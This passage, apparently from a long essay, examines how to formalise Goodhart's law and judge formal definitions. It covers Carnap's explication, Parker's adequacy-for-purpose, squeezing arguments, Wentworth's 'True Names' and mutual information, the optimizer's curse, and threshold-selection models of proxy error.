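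Carnap also compared ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of evading the question of how to use a pocketknife properly. Patrick Maher, who otherwise defends explication, thinks this comparison misses the point, because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's puzzled person does have a question about the ordinary concept. Justus answers on Carnap's behalf that someone who struggles with an ordinary word in ordinary circumstances needs a dictionary, and that anyone who still struggles after consulting one is probably expecting too much of the word.

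Zeno's paradox is Carnap's best example because the new mathematics clearly answers the old question by showing that the runner reaches the end. Strawson's objection is strongest where the link between the new result and the old question is missing. Suppose the dean asks whether rewarding papers will damage research, and a mathematician proves that the correlation between paper count and research value tends to zero among the most productive departments. If he then tells her that Goodhart's law applies and she should drop the policy, he has changed the subject, because the correlation can be zero even if all those departments do excellent research. He could avoid the charge by adding an argument that connects the correlation with damage, or by telling her that he has answered a different question.

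*Pluralist conceptual engineering* (2025) would weaken the objection. It builds on Wittgenstein and associates a word with a family of concepts, so a philosopher can introduce a new concept without replacing the old one. This suits the name "Goodhart's law", which already covers decoupling, shortfall, reversal and net harm. But an argument that starts with one of these concepts and ends with another is still flawed.

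### Does a more informative model have to be less faithful?

Tarski wanted a formal account to match the old notion, and Carnap also wanted the new concept to produce results that the old one could not. Dutilh Novaes (2014), in *Two conceptions of criteria of adequacy for formalization*, noticed that these aims conflict, because a formal account is more fruitful if it reveals something that was not visible in the informal concept. She and Erich Reck later called this problem the "paradox of adequate formalization". A formal account has to resemble the informal concept closely enough to be an account of it. But it also has to differ for anyone to learn from it, and the more they learn, the further the account seems to move from what people meant.

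The argument resembles the older paradox of analysis, which says that a correct analysis of a concept only repeats what everyone who has the concept already knows. Both assume that an account of a concept can tell us something new only if it differs from the concept. Tarski's definition of truth is a counterexample. It matches the accepted equivalence for every sentence of the language it covers, yet he used it to prove that in most branches of mathematics some true sentences have no proof. People who accept each equivalence can still be surprised by what follows from all of them together. Tarski did depart from ordinary usage when he excluded languages that can describe the truth of their own sentences, but he did so to avoid a contradiction.

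In other cases, a concept loses some similarity to ordinary usage and gains something in return. Zoologists stopped counting whales as fish and gained better generalisations. But the size of the gain varies a great deal, and the abandoned psychological quantities show that a concept can move away from ordinary usage and gain nothing. This pattern is a trade-off. Dutilh Novaes and Reck reject that description as too weak because similarity remains indispensable, but their reason shows only that some minimum of similarity is required. A trade-off can include a minimum requirement without being paradoxical, as when a person buying a car trades speed against price but insists on brakes.

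It can be hard to tell whether a surprising result is a discovery about the concept or a sign that the definition fits it badly. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign" case, the proxy's correlation with the goal fades but the proxy stays worth maximising. Some readers will see this as a discovery about Goodhart's law, and others as evidence that correlation is the wrong test of a "good measure". One way to decide is to check what competent users of the concept said about such cases before they saw the theorem. If they had a firm opinion and the definition contradicts it, the definition fits badly. If they had never considered such cases, the result may be new knowledge.

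### Adequacy for a purpose

So far the question has been whether an exact concept fits an informal one. Many formal treatments of Goodhart's law also give a simplified description of some process, such as a regulator selecting states or an agent learning to exploit the regulator's proxy. These descriptions are false in many details, as their makers usually know, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are true as a whole.

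The philosopher of science Wendy Parker holds that one should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. In the stronger of her two senses, a model is adequate if people who use it in a given way, under given circumstances, are very likely to achieve what they want. For example, a computer model of the sea-level rise from a hurricane is adequate for warning coastal towns if forecasters who run it in their usual way will almost always be right about whether the water will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. A single correct forecast could be luck, so it would satisfy only her weaker sense, which requires success on one occasion.

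On this view, how closely a model resembles the world is only part of what matters. A simplification may be harmless with one method of estimating the starting conditions but ruin the results with another, because it enlarges the second method's errors. Equations can be accurate but so complicated that nobody who reads them understands why anything happens. Scientists sometimes leave out a process they know is real to find out how much difference it makes.

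The same model of Goodhart's law can therefore be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another. A coach who selects players by a noisy test can use the regressional model to work out how far to discount a high score, if he knows how much ability and noise each vary. He can't use it to predict what happens once players start to practise the test itself, because in the model nobody reacts to being measured. Adequacy also depends on the user. A model that is adequate for a researcher may be useless to the dean if it requires her to know the size of the errors among the very best plans, which she cannot observe.

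Parker's standard is not enough on its own, because a good model of the tides is adequate for its purpose but has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. A modeller who wants to call her model a model of Goodhart's law also has to show that it produces something people would recognise as the effect.

### Definitions, models and theorems

Writers on Goodhart's law offer definitions, models and theorems, often in the same paper, and readers can easily credit one with the strengths of another. A *definition* specifies when a term applies, for instance when a measure has ceased to be good. A *model* represents a process in which this might happen. A *theorem* states that under certain assumptions it does happen or that it cannot.

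A small example contains all three. Define failure as net harm, so that a measure fails if the plan with the highest proxy value is worth less than present practice. As a model, assume that the dean can choose any plan on a finite list and that the error, M minus G, is never larger than some number c in either direction. It follows that the plan she chooses is worth at most 2c less than the best plan. To prove this, call the chosen plan "top" and the most valuable one "best":

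G(top) ≥ M(top) − c ≥ M(best) − c ≥ G(best) − 2c

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the chosen plan has the highest proxy value. In the dean's original table, the largest error is 2 and the best plan is worth 6, so the theorem guarantees a value of only 2. Present practice is worth 5, so this guarantee doesn't rule out net harm. If errors never exceeded half a point, the theorem would guarantee 5, and net harm would be impossible.

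We judge the theorem by checking its proof, and no fact about universities can refute it. We judge the model by whether it is adequate for advising the dean. It probably isn't, because researchers who split their studies into ever more papers can push the error past any limit she had in mind. We judge the definition by comparing it with the informal concept. It captures the worry that targets do damage, but Strathern was writing about measures as evidence, and the theorem does not guarantee that the count is good evidence. Even with errors of at most half a point, the count can rank two plans in the wrong order if their values differ by less than one point.

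A mistake about one of the three does not make the other two wrong. The error in Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial example is in a mathematical claim, and it does not affect their idea that an agent can exploit a regulator's selection rule. Nor does a correct proof show that a doubtful definition is a good one. Someone who defined a "target" as a measure that people have learned to fake could derive Strathern's sentence in one line, but only because the definition already contains the conclusion.

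A faithful definition does not have to make Goodhart's law true. Tarski stressed that his definition of truth implies nothing about whether anyone may assert that snow is white. Similarly, a modeller can define the failure of a measure exactly as people understand it and then find that it happens only under special conditions, or only to some measures. The saying would then be false as a universal law, and showing this would be a merit of the definition. Österblom quotes the statistician Leland Wilkinson's advice to write "IQ test score" instead of "intelligence" when that is what one has measured. A researcher who has proved something about correlations among the top 1% of options can likewise describe the result in those terms, and argue separately that it is what people fear when a measure becomes a target.

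## Tests for a proposed formal definition

A modeller who has chosen a sense of "Goodhart's law" and written down a definition still has to find out whether the definition fits. The usual kinds of evidence in mathematics and science don't settle this. Mathematicians can derive theorems from axioms that match nothing anyone had in mind, and scientists validate a theory by its predictions. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair describes his own attempts to formalise concepts as not really mathematics or science. Seven checks can expose a bad definition, but a definition can pass any of them for the wrong reason.

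### 1. Run clear cases in both directions

The modeller should check that her definition includes the agreed examples and excludes the agreed non-examples. Suppose she adopts El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlation test. It correctly counts the dean's paper count as a failed measure, but it also counts shoe size, which was never a good measure of programming skill, so the definition is too broad. She can repair it by requiring a positive correlation before selection. Suppose a colleague instead counts a measure as failed only if the goal falls to its lowest attainable value. The dean ends with plan F, worth 4, while a department that does hardly any research is worth 1, so the colleague's definition is too narrow to include the dean's paper count, the standard example.

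Philosophers and computer scientists have used this test heavily on the concept of a cause. The simplest definition is that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Suppose a girl and a boy each throw a stone at a bottle. The girl's stone shatters it, and the boy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without her throw, so the definition wrongly denies that she broke it. If she throws alone, the definition also counts as a cause every passer-by who could have caught the stone. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl defend their more elaborate definition partly by arguing that it handles examples that were problems for other definitions.

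A definition that passes these tests has been checked against only the few examples people thought of. There are 65,536 ways an event can depend on four yes-or-no conditions, and nobody has intuitions about more than a handful of them.

### 2. Prove that only one quantity has the required properties

The AI researcher Alex Turner illustrates this test with a castaway who has to reinvent the measurement of information. The castaway's first guess is that an observation o gives information about a hypothesis h by raising its probability:

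information gained = P(h | o) − P(h)

This fits the examples he has in mind, such as a friend telling him an address. But astronomers who trust Newton's mechanics might discover that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way the theory does not predict. If their confidence in the theory falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the formula gives −0.39, as if they had lost information, when they have learned something important.

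Turner's advice is to write down what the quantity must satisfy and then prove that nothing else satisfies it. For information he lists four properties:

- The surer one is of an outcome, the less one learns from it.
- Information is never negative.
- A completely predictable event gives none.
- The information from independent events adds up.

Let I(p) be the information from an event of probability p. Two independent events with probabilities p and q both happen with probability pq, so additivity means that I(pq) = I(p) + I(q). If a fair coin toss gives one unit, a *bit*, then two tosses give I(1/4) = 2 and three give I(1/8) = 3. An event of probability 1/√2 must give half a bit, because two such events together have probability 1/2. Repeating the argument fixes I at points as close together as one likes, and because I falls as p rises, it cannot jump about between them. The only solution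 is I(p) = −log₂ p, known as *surprisal*. Its average over all outcomes is the *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. Turner also recommends building new concepts from trusted parts, as entropy is built from an average and surprisal.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved a similar theorem about entropy in 1948. One of his conditions was that splitting a choice into stages must not change the total entropy. For example, a choice among three options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. One can make the same choice by tossing a fair coin (1 bit) and, half of the time, choosing between two options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 (0.92 bits). The total is 1 + 0.92/2, which is also 1.46 bits. Shannon proved that only entropy, up to the choice of unit, meets this condition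 and two simpler ones. He thought the theorem mainly made his definitions plausible, and that their real justification would be their consequences.

A proof of this kind lets people debate single properties instead of the whole definition, which makes disagreements easier to settle. For instance, one can reasonably doubt that information is never negative. Suppose it rains on one day in seven overall, but on half of all cloudy days. Someone who sees clouds becomes more uncertain about whether it will rain, as the entropy rises from 0.59 bits to 1 bit. If information means a fall in uncertainty, the clouds gave them −0.41 bits, although the average over all possible skies can't be negative.

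A list of sensible properties is worth little without a proof that only one definition satisfies them. Wentworth, in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, imagines the statistician Karl Pearson proposing the square of the correlation as a measure of information. It is zero when there is no information, one when there is perfect information, and symmetric between the two variables. The fourth power of the correlation also has these properties, so the list gives no reason to prefer the square.

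### 3. Squeeze the informal concept between two formal ones

The logician Georg Kreisel found an argument that can show an informal concept applies to exactly the same things as a formal one. Dean and Kurokawa (2021), in *On the methodology of informal rigour*, treat it as a special case of a broader method, in which one reflects on an intuitive notion until it is precise enough that one can answer questions about it mathematically.

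The method in *Squeezing arguments* (Smith, 2010) uses two exact concepts: S, which is clearly sufficient for the informal concept, and N, which is clearly necessary for it. If one can prove that everything that falls under N also falls under S, then all three concepts must cover the same things, because the informal concept lies between S and N.

Kreisel applied this to logical validity. Informally, an argument is valid in virtue of its form if its premises can't be true and its conclusion false, whatever its non-logical words mean and however the world turns out. For arguments in first-order logic, the standard language of "and", "not", "all" and "some", the squeeze works as follows:

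1. An argument with a proof in a standard system is valid, because each rule of the system preserves truth and so does a chain of them.
2. A valid argument has no counterexample about the natural numbers. For example, "some A are B, some A are C, so some B are C" is invalid, because some numbers are even and some are odd but none are both.
3. An argument with no counterexample about the natural numbers has a proof. This is a consequence of the completeness theorem for first-order logic.

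The informal notion of validity doesn't specify what kinds of things words may refer to, for instance whether they may refer to collections too large to be sets. The squeeze shows that the same arguments are valid however this is settled.

For most concepts, no theorem can close the gap between the sufficient condition and the necessary one. As Smith notes, a man over seven foot is tall and a tall man is over five foot, but plenty of men are in between. The dean faces the same gap when she asks whether following the paper count was a mistake. It clearly was if the count picked the worst plan and clearly wasn't if it picked the best, but Plan F is neither. If she had only two plans to choose from, with different values, any plan that wasn't the best would be the worst, and the squeeze would succeed.

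Smith also rejects the philosopher Hartry Field's view that a squeeze can start from raw intuition. Ordinary ideas of validity don't settle whether "the cup contains water" validly implies "the cup contains H₂O", or whether everything follows from a contradiction, so someone has to sharpen them first, and could do it in more than one way. *Squeezing arguments and the plurality of informal notions* likewise argues that Kreisel's argument fails to single out one informal notion of validity. Kreisel's argument does show that no further choices remain after a modest amount of sharpening. Even then, the result concerns only what the term applies to, not what it means. Smith makes this point in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* about the thesis that the functions one can compute by a step-by-step procedure are exactly the "recursive" functions of mathematical logic.

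"Good measure" is still an imprecise, informal concept. A modeller could sharpen it to "leaves the goal no lower than the status quo", but that is already almost a formal definition, so a squeezing argument would add little.

### 4. Change descriptions that should not matter

A definition's verdict on a case should not depend on arbitrary choices in how the case is described. Utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome, has no natural zero or unit. Suppose a modeller counts a measure as failed when the chosen option's error, its proxy score minus its value, is positive. If the chosen option is plan F, with 6 papers and 4 points of value, the error is 2 and the measure has failed. If she records value in half-points, plan F is worth 8, the error is −2, and the measure has succeeded, although nothing at the university has changed. Correlation passes this test because changing the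 unit or zero doesn't affect it. Neth also uses changes of scale, along with counterexamples, to test formal claims about proxies.

Deciding which changes are harmless is difficult. In the dean's table, plan F is worth 4, the same as the average for a random choice. Squaring every value keeps the plans in the same order, but it raises the average to 18.7 and plan F only to 16, so plan F now does net harm by that baseline. If the numbers only rank the plans, squaring is a harmless relabelling, and a random choice was never a usable baseline. If they also represent which gambles the dean would accept, squaring misrepresents her preferences, and the changed verdict is not a flaw in the definition.

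A definition can also be stable because it leaves out too much. A reader of one of Wentworth's posts pointed out that, for a number from 1 to 10, learning whether it is even gives one bit, and so does learning whether it is above 5½. Entropy doesn't change when the labels are shuffled, so it doesn't distinguish the two facts, even though only the second is much use to a host who has to guess how many chairs to put out.

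### 5. Hide the suggestive names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as achievements. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his charge that a researcher who does this is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". McDermott suggested calling the main loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. *Truly Part of You* repeats another of his examples, a program that represented happiness by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. The program looks much less impressive when STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073.

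Turner applies the same idea to formulas. If we rename the castaway's measure "met32vfs" and give its variables equally meaningless names, a reader sees one probability minus another and thinks of growing confidence, not information.

The regressional model of Goodhart's law does badly on this test. Without the names, the model says that A is the sum of B and random noise, so when A is very high, B tends to be lower than A. A statistician would recognise measurement error or regression to the mean, and few people would think of targets. This supports the critics who say that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart at all. A bare model of reversal, in which B rises and then falls as someone pushes A up, does a little better, but it describes a drug overdose equally well. To bring Goodhart's law to mind, a model probably has to include someone pushing A up because it used to correlate with B.

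Whether someone recognises a concept in its formal definition depends partly on their training. An engineer recognises −Σ p log p because she has seen it in textbooks, which is no evidence that the formula captures the informal concept. A definition can also be good even if readers don't recognise the concept in it. For example, few field ecologists would see the balance of nature in the ε and δ of Lyapunov's definition of stability.

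### 6. Derive consequences nobody planned

A correct definition should also give correct results about matters its author wasn't thinking of. In *3C’s*, John Wentworth and David Lorell make this test part of a method whose three steps are cognition, convergence and corroboration. They illustrate the method with the concept of purpose, as in "the heart's purpose is to pump blood".

*Cognition* examines what goes on in a person's mind when she ascribes a purpose to something. It concludes that when she says the heart is for pumping blood, she thinks of it as the product of some process that optimised it for that.

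*Convergence* is about why different people agree on this. Thousands of years before anyone knew about evolution, people could tell that living things looked optimised, so there must be a pattern in a heron itself, or in its immediate surroundings, that they all recognise. Wentworth and Lorell tentatively suggest that the pattern is many parts in improbable states, all improbable "in a consistent direction", the one that keeps the heron alive. Ideally, one would then prove that many kinds of mind would recognise this pattern.

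*Corroboration* checks that the pattern is purpose and not something else people agree on, such as dogs. If the proposal is right, we should be able to prove that such patterns occur in roughly the systems that something has optimised, and hardly anywhere else. Wentworth and Lorell haven't proved this, and they offer the example only to show the method.

One reader asked how the method would distinguish a beak that evolved for certain foods from one that became large by accident. The reply was to look at other features, because a beak that selection shaped for a food should suit it in several ways, in shape as well as size, whereas an accident would rarely produce more than one. A biologist could check this consequence, which the original proposal was not designed to produce.

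Such results are better evidence than agreed cases, because the modeller could not have fitted her definition to them. A failure is harder to interpret, because the mistake may be in the formula, the intuition or the theory of how minds work. Wentworth and Lorell tell the reader to "use magic" to find out which. Another reader added that a result contradicting the intuition may mean that the modeller has found a better concept, which is close to Carnap's view of similarity.

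The correlation test also cannot determine whether a measure has failed if the dean keeps only the plan with the most papers. The variance of M among the surviving plans is then zero, so the formula for correlation becomes 0/0. This is the case where the pressure is greatest, and also the most realistic one, since a department adopts one plan. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider smaller and smaller top shares of the options, which avoids the problem if there are infinitely many options but not if there are six.

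### 7. Drop the assumptions one at a time

A modeller who removes each assumption in turn learns which ones the result depends on. Turner's four properties are a good exercise. Without additivity, many other measures qualify, such as 1 − p. This measure gives 1/2 for one fair coin toss, so additivity would require 1 for two tosses, but the measure gives 3/4.

The requirement that a certain event gives no information is redundant. A certain event is independent of every other event, so additivity gives I(p) = I(p) + I(1), and I(1) must be zero. The requirement that information is never negative is also redundant, because I(p) falls to zero as p rises to 1. Dropping only the requirement that more probable outcomes give less information admits just one more measure, a useless one that assigns zero to every event.

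These last two properties matter because log p qualifies if both are dropped. Under that measure, all information is negative and rare events give the least. Either property alone rules out log p, so a modeller who drops assumptions only one at a time will miss pairs like this, where at least one of the two is needed.

For Goodhart's law, this test often matters more than the proof. For example, Maxwell's argument for maximising an imperfect proxy failed when the size of the error depended on the goal.

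### True Names

Wentworth proposes a more ambitious standard in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He calls a mathematical formulation of a concept its *True Name* if the formulation keeps working as intended even when someone optimises hard for it. If people could find the True Name of whatever they want, Goodhart's law would not be a problem. Wentworth rejects the common belief that every formulation is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail, and his main counterexample is mutual information.

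Suppose engineers build a secure device that unavoidably emits a faint radio signal. To keep the signal from revealing anything secret, they design it to have zero correlation with the device's internal signals. An eavesdropper then recovers the secret using more complicated statistics. For example, let the secret X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the radio signal Y be X². The correlation between X and Y is zero, but anyone who receives Y = 0 knows that X = 0.

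*Mutual information* is the average amount by which one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. The secret starts with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The signal reveals the secret completely a third of the time and otherwise leaves 1 bit, so the average remaining entropy is 0.67 bits. The mutual information is therefore 0.92 bits, which shows the leak that correlation missed. According to *Mutual information*, an encyclopedia article, the quantity is zero only if the two variables are independent, so it captures every kind of dependence, not just the kind that covariance measures. Wentworth argues that if the engineers achieve zero mutual information, nobody can extract the secret from the radio signal, however clever they are.

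In the fictional version of this story, set at Bell Telephone, the company could have kept the correlation test and added the requirement that other functions of X and Y, such as X² and sin Y, also be uncorrelated. The list of requirements would soon have become unmanageable as the company added more functions, and Shannon's quantity made the list unnecessary.

Wentworth admits that people often succeed without a True Name. Competitive markets and reputations produced good nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets, and one-time pads, a method of encryption, looked secure before anyone could prove it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong because they couldn't tell which parts were essential. Wentworth's "real acid test" is a form of corroboration. It requires showing, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the formulation also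 has the other properties one expects of the concept.

### Objections to the mutual-information example

In the replies to *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information, because that would take an infinite sample. If two independent fair coins each land heads, heads, tails in three flips, the mutual information computed from those three pairs is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. He added that in a physical device the true value is never exactly zero.

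Wentworth answered that engineers can design for a property they could not verify in an arbitrary system, just as programmers avoid infinite loops even though no general method can detect them all. He also argued that Goodhart problems come from proxies that fail badly somewhere, not from proxies that are slightly off everywhere. This is a fair reply, but how small a leak must be depends on how the system is used. If each signal reveals a thousandth of a bit about a 128-bit key and the noise is fresh each time, an eavesdropper needs at least 128,000 signals to learn the whole key, which a device that transmits constantly may send within a day. Engineers can calculate this minimum from the amount of information leaked per signal, but they could not have calculated it from a small correlation.

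Another reader called the claim "flat out wrong" for a different reason. Two signals can together determine a secret even if neither alone gives any information about it. For example, let the radio signal R be a random bit, and let the device's electricity use E be 0 if R equals the secret bit K and 1 if it doesn't. E is then the *exclusive or* of K and R, and all four combinations of K and R are equally likely.

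| Radio signal (R) | Electricity use (E) | Secret bit (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An eavesdropper who learns only R still finds K equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true of someone who learns only the electricity use E, so I(K; R) and I(K; E) are both zero. But someone who observes both can read K off the table, so I(K; R, E) is 1 bit, which is the entire secret. The one-time pad uses the same table. The sender transmits E and keeps the pad R hidden, which keeps the message secret until someone learns R.

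The flaw is in the engineers' design, not in the formula. They should have required zero mutual information between the secret and everything the eavesdropper can observe, taken together. Even a perfect formula covers only the variables that someone thought to include, and an adversary will look for one that they left out.

Mutual information can also be too strict. Most modern encryption uses a key much shorter than the message, so the encrypted text does contain information about the message, but extracting it would take more computation than anyone can perform. Mutual information counts this as a leak, even though an eavesdropper couldn't exploit it in practice. For a security engineer, this error is safer than missing a real leak, but it means that mutual information matches "information someone could use" only if that person has unlimited computing power.

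Others doubted that every concept has a True Name. One asked what the True Name of a crab would be. Another argued that human values are messy, as is any procedure for pointing to them. Wentworth replied that things tend to look messy until someone finds their mathematical form, and that force, temperature and probability were once vague intuitions too. His list shows that some vague concepts have exact and durable formulations. But it includes only successes, so it can't show how often such a search succeeds, and it gives no particular reason to expect an exact formulation of "good measure".

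### Is robustness what makes a definition right?

Wentworth originally described a True Name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation. Scott Garrabrant objected that the important feature is generality, which precision may even work against. He thought robustness under optimisation was much closer but still not right, because it is a consequence of having the right formulation. Similarly, he argued, objects with a lot of inertia are hard to push, but "it is robust to people trying to push it" doesn't define inertia. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" in the post. He agreed that robustness does not define a True Name, but thought it might be a sufficient condition.

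Whether robustness is sufficient depends on what "robust" means. The number of days since New Year would be a worthless measure of research, even though nobody can manipulate it. Wentworth means that a formulation must continue to work *as intended*, which rules out the day count, but only because "as intended" already requires a match with the concept. Garrabrant's view better fits how the idea can be used in practice. A formulation that breaks under pressure was not the right one, but one that has held so far may be right or may not have been tested hard enough in the right place.

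### When the tests become the target

A modeller who wants her definition to pass will be tempted to adjust it until it does. The four clear cases and four clear non-cases of Goodhart's law are easy to fit this way. A definition that lists the four cases classifies all eight correctly but can't be used to classify a ninth. A definition that assigns verdicts at random, with even odds, has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, so someone who tries 256 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does. Deliberate patching is much quicker, because any definition can be made to match all eight by adding at most eight exceptions.

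The number of cases a definition gets right is a proxy for its faithfulness to the concept, so raising that number can make the definition worse, just as further training made Fronsdal's neural network worse. Other tests can be abused in the same way. A modeller can choose the required properties because they single out the formula she already likes, or show the disguised formula to more and more readers until one recognises it.

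Machine learning researchers usually guard against overfitting by keeping some data out of training, and the same method works for formal definitions. A colleague can collect cases that the modeller has not seen, along with verdicts from people who don't know her definition. The modeller can also write down the required properties before she has a formula. Once she revises the definition in response to a held-out case, that case is no longer an independent test, and she needs a new one.

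## Models in which the proxy is the goal plus an error

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy is M = G + X, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and X is the error. Several papers start from this equation and differ mainly in what they assume about X. Two older findings about the same equation show how much follows from error alone.

### Regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse

Suppose a pupil's skill is 60, 70 or 80, luck changes her test score by −10, 0 or +10, and all nine combinations are equally common. A score of 80 can come from a skill of 80 with neutral luck or a skill of 70 with good luck. Pupils who score 80 therefore have an average skill of 75, and they will average 75 on a second test. Their average falls because the first score overstated their skill on average, not because their skill declined. This is *regression to the mean*, which Francis Galton described in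 the 1880s after finding that very tall parents tend to have children who are tall, but less so.

The *optimizer's curse* is the same effect in a decision-maker's estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose two options are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 9 if both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 11. It averages 10.5, so the expected disappointment is 0.5. With ten such options, the expected disappointment is almost 1.

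Smith and Winkler's example, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options with a true value of 0 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a decision-maker who picks that option is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation, it averages 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by three, it averages 0.07, and she picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the original paper, where a faulty simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

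The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the value expected for that kind of option before estimating it. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as does an overlapping paper from the following year. This analysis models the spread of the true values as well as the errors. Shrinking changes the choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 2 whose error has variance 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 whose error has variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, so the option with the lower estimate is the better choice.

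Like regressional Goodhart, the curse guarantees only disappointment, which is not one of the four outcomes. In the example with two equal options, no better choice existed.

### Errors that are small everywhere

If the error is never larger than e in either direction, the option that maximises M is worth at most 2e less than the best option, by the same argument as for the dean's plans. The loss can come arbitrarily close to 2e. With e = 1, an option worth 10 may score 9 while an option worth 8.01 scores 9.01, so maximising M selects the second option and loses 1.99.

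This rules out net harm relative to any baseline at least 2e below the best option. A model of serious damage must therefore allow a large error somewhere. The models below limit only the typical size of the error, such as its variance, so rare errors can be of any size.

### Selection by threshold

In these models the options have a probability distribution, and optimising means discarding every option whose proxy value is below a threshold t and picking one of the rest at random. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure. Most of the results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad options are equally likely to have an error of any given size.

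A small example shows why the tail of the error matters so much. Let G be 0 or 1 with equal probability. An option worth 1 passes if its error is at least t − 1, and an option worth 0 passes if its error is at least t. The composition of the survivors depends only on how much more likely the first event is than the second:

P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t)

If the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, this ratio grows without limit as t rises. If the chance that the error exceeds x is e^(−x), the ratio is always e, or about 2.7, once t is at least 1. If that chance is 1/x² (for x of 1 or more), the ratio is 4 at t = 2 but only 1.23 at t = 10, and it tends to 1. These ratios give the survivors the following average goal values, compared with 0.5 for a random pick.

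| Error | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
| Exponential | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Heavy tail (1/x²) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

More pressure always helps when the error is normal, but stops helping when the error is exponential. When the error is heavy-tailed, the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then reverses, falling back towards 0.5. It falls because someone who demands a proxy value of 10 mostly gets options with an error of 9 or more, which are nearly as common among the worthless options as among the good ones.

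### El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out the average goal value and the correlation between M and G among the survivors for several combinations of goal and error.

- **Uniform goal, exponential error.** All goal values between 0 and 1 are equally common. The average goal rises to a plateau, where the correlation is exactly zero.
- **Normal goal, normal error.** The correlation tends to zero, but very slowly, and the average goal keeps rising.
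- **Uniform goal, power-law error.** A power law is a heavy tail like 1/x². The average goal rises and then falls back to that of a random pick, while the correlation becomes negative before returning to zero.
- **Power-law goal, power-law error.** If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative.

The correlation is negative because, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the more it exceeds that minimum on average. In the 1/x² example with t = 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10, and such errors average 20. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and these average 18, so its proxy value averages 19. Among the options that reach the threshold, those worth 0 therefore have higher proxy values on average than those worth 1.

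For a uniform goal and a log-normal error, numerical calculations suggested that the average goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high as the threshold increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not prove this, and they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. For a log-normal error, P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t) also tends to 1, so any second rise must be temporary and the average goal must eventually return to 0.5, though perhaps only at thresholds too extreme for the calculation to reach.

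### How selective can one safely be?

Based on their results, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that keeping a smaller share of the options than ε can be counterproductive, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the error and the goal are independent, the correlation between proxy and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²), so ε can be calculated from the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, their rule means keeping at least the top 49% (48% by their formula). With a correlation of 0.99, the minimum is 14%, and keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

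The paper's calculations for the uniform goal contain a scaling mistake. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the error's standard deviation should be ε/√12. The paper gives the variance as 1 and multiplies by √12 instead of dividing, which makes the error twelve times too large. The mistake does not affect which tails lead to a plateau or a reversal, but it changes the numbers considerably. For an exponential error with ε = 0.1, the paper's formulas put the plateau at an average goal of 0.71, starting when about 33% of the options remain. The correct values are 0.97 and 3%.

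The best share to keep can also be derived directly for a small power-law error. Write the threshold as 1 + c. An option with error X passes if its goal value is at least 1 + c − X. For each error, the top X − c of the goal's range therefore passes, and these options fall short of 1 by (X − c)/2 on average. If s is the share of all options that pass and σ is the error's standard deviation, averaging over the errors gives

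average shortfall among survivors = (s + σ²/s) / 2

This is smallest when s = σ, so the best share is about ε/√12, or 0.29ε. (The derivation ignores the rare errors larger than the whole range of the goal.)

| Correlation | ε | El-Mhamdi and Hoang's limit | Limit with the correct scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 49% | 14% |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14% | 4% |
| 0.99995 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.3% |

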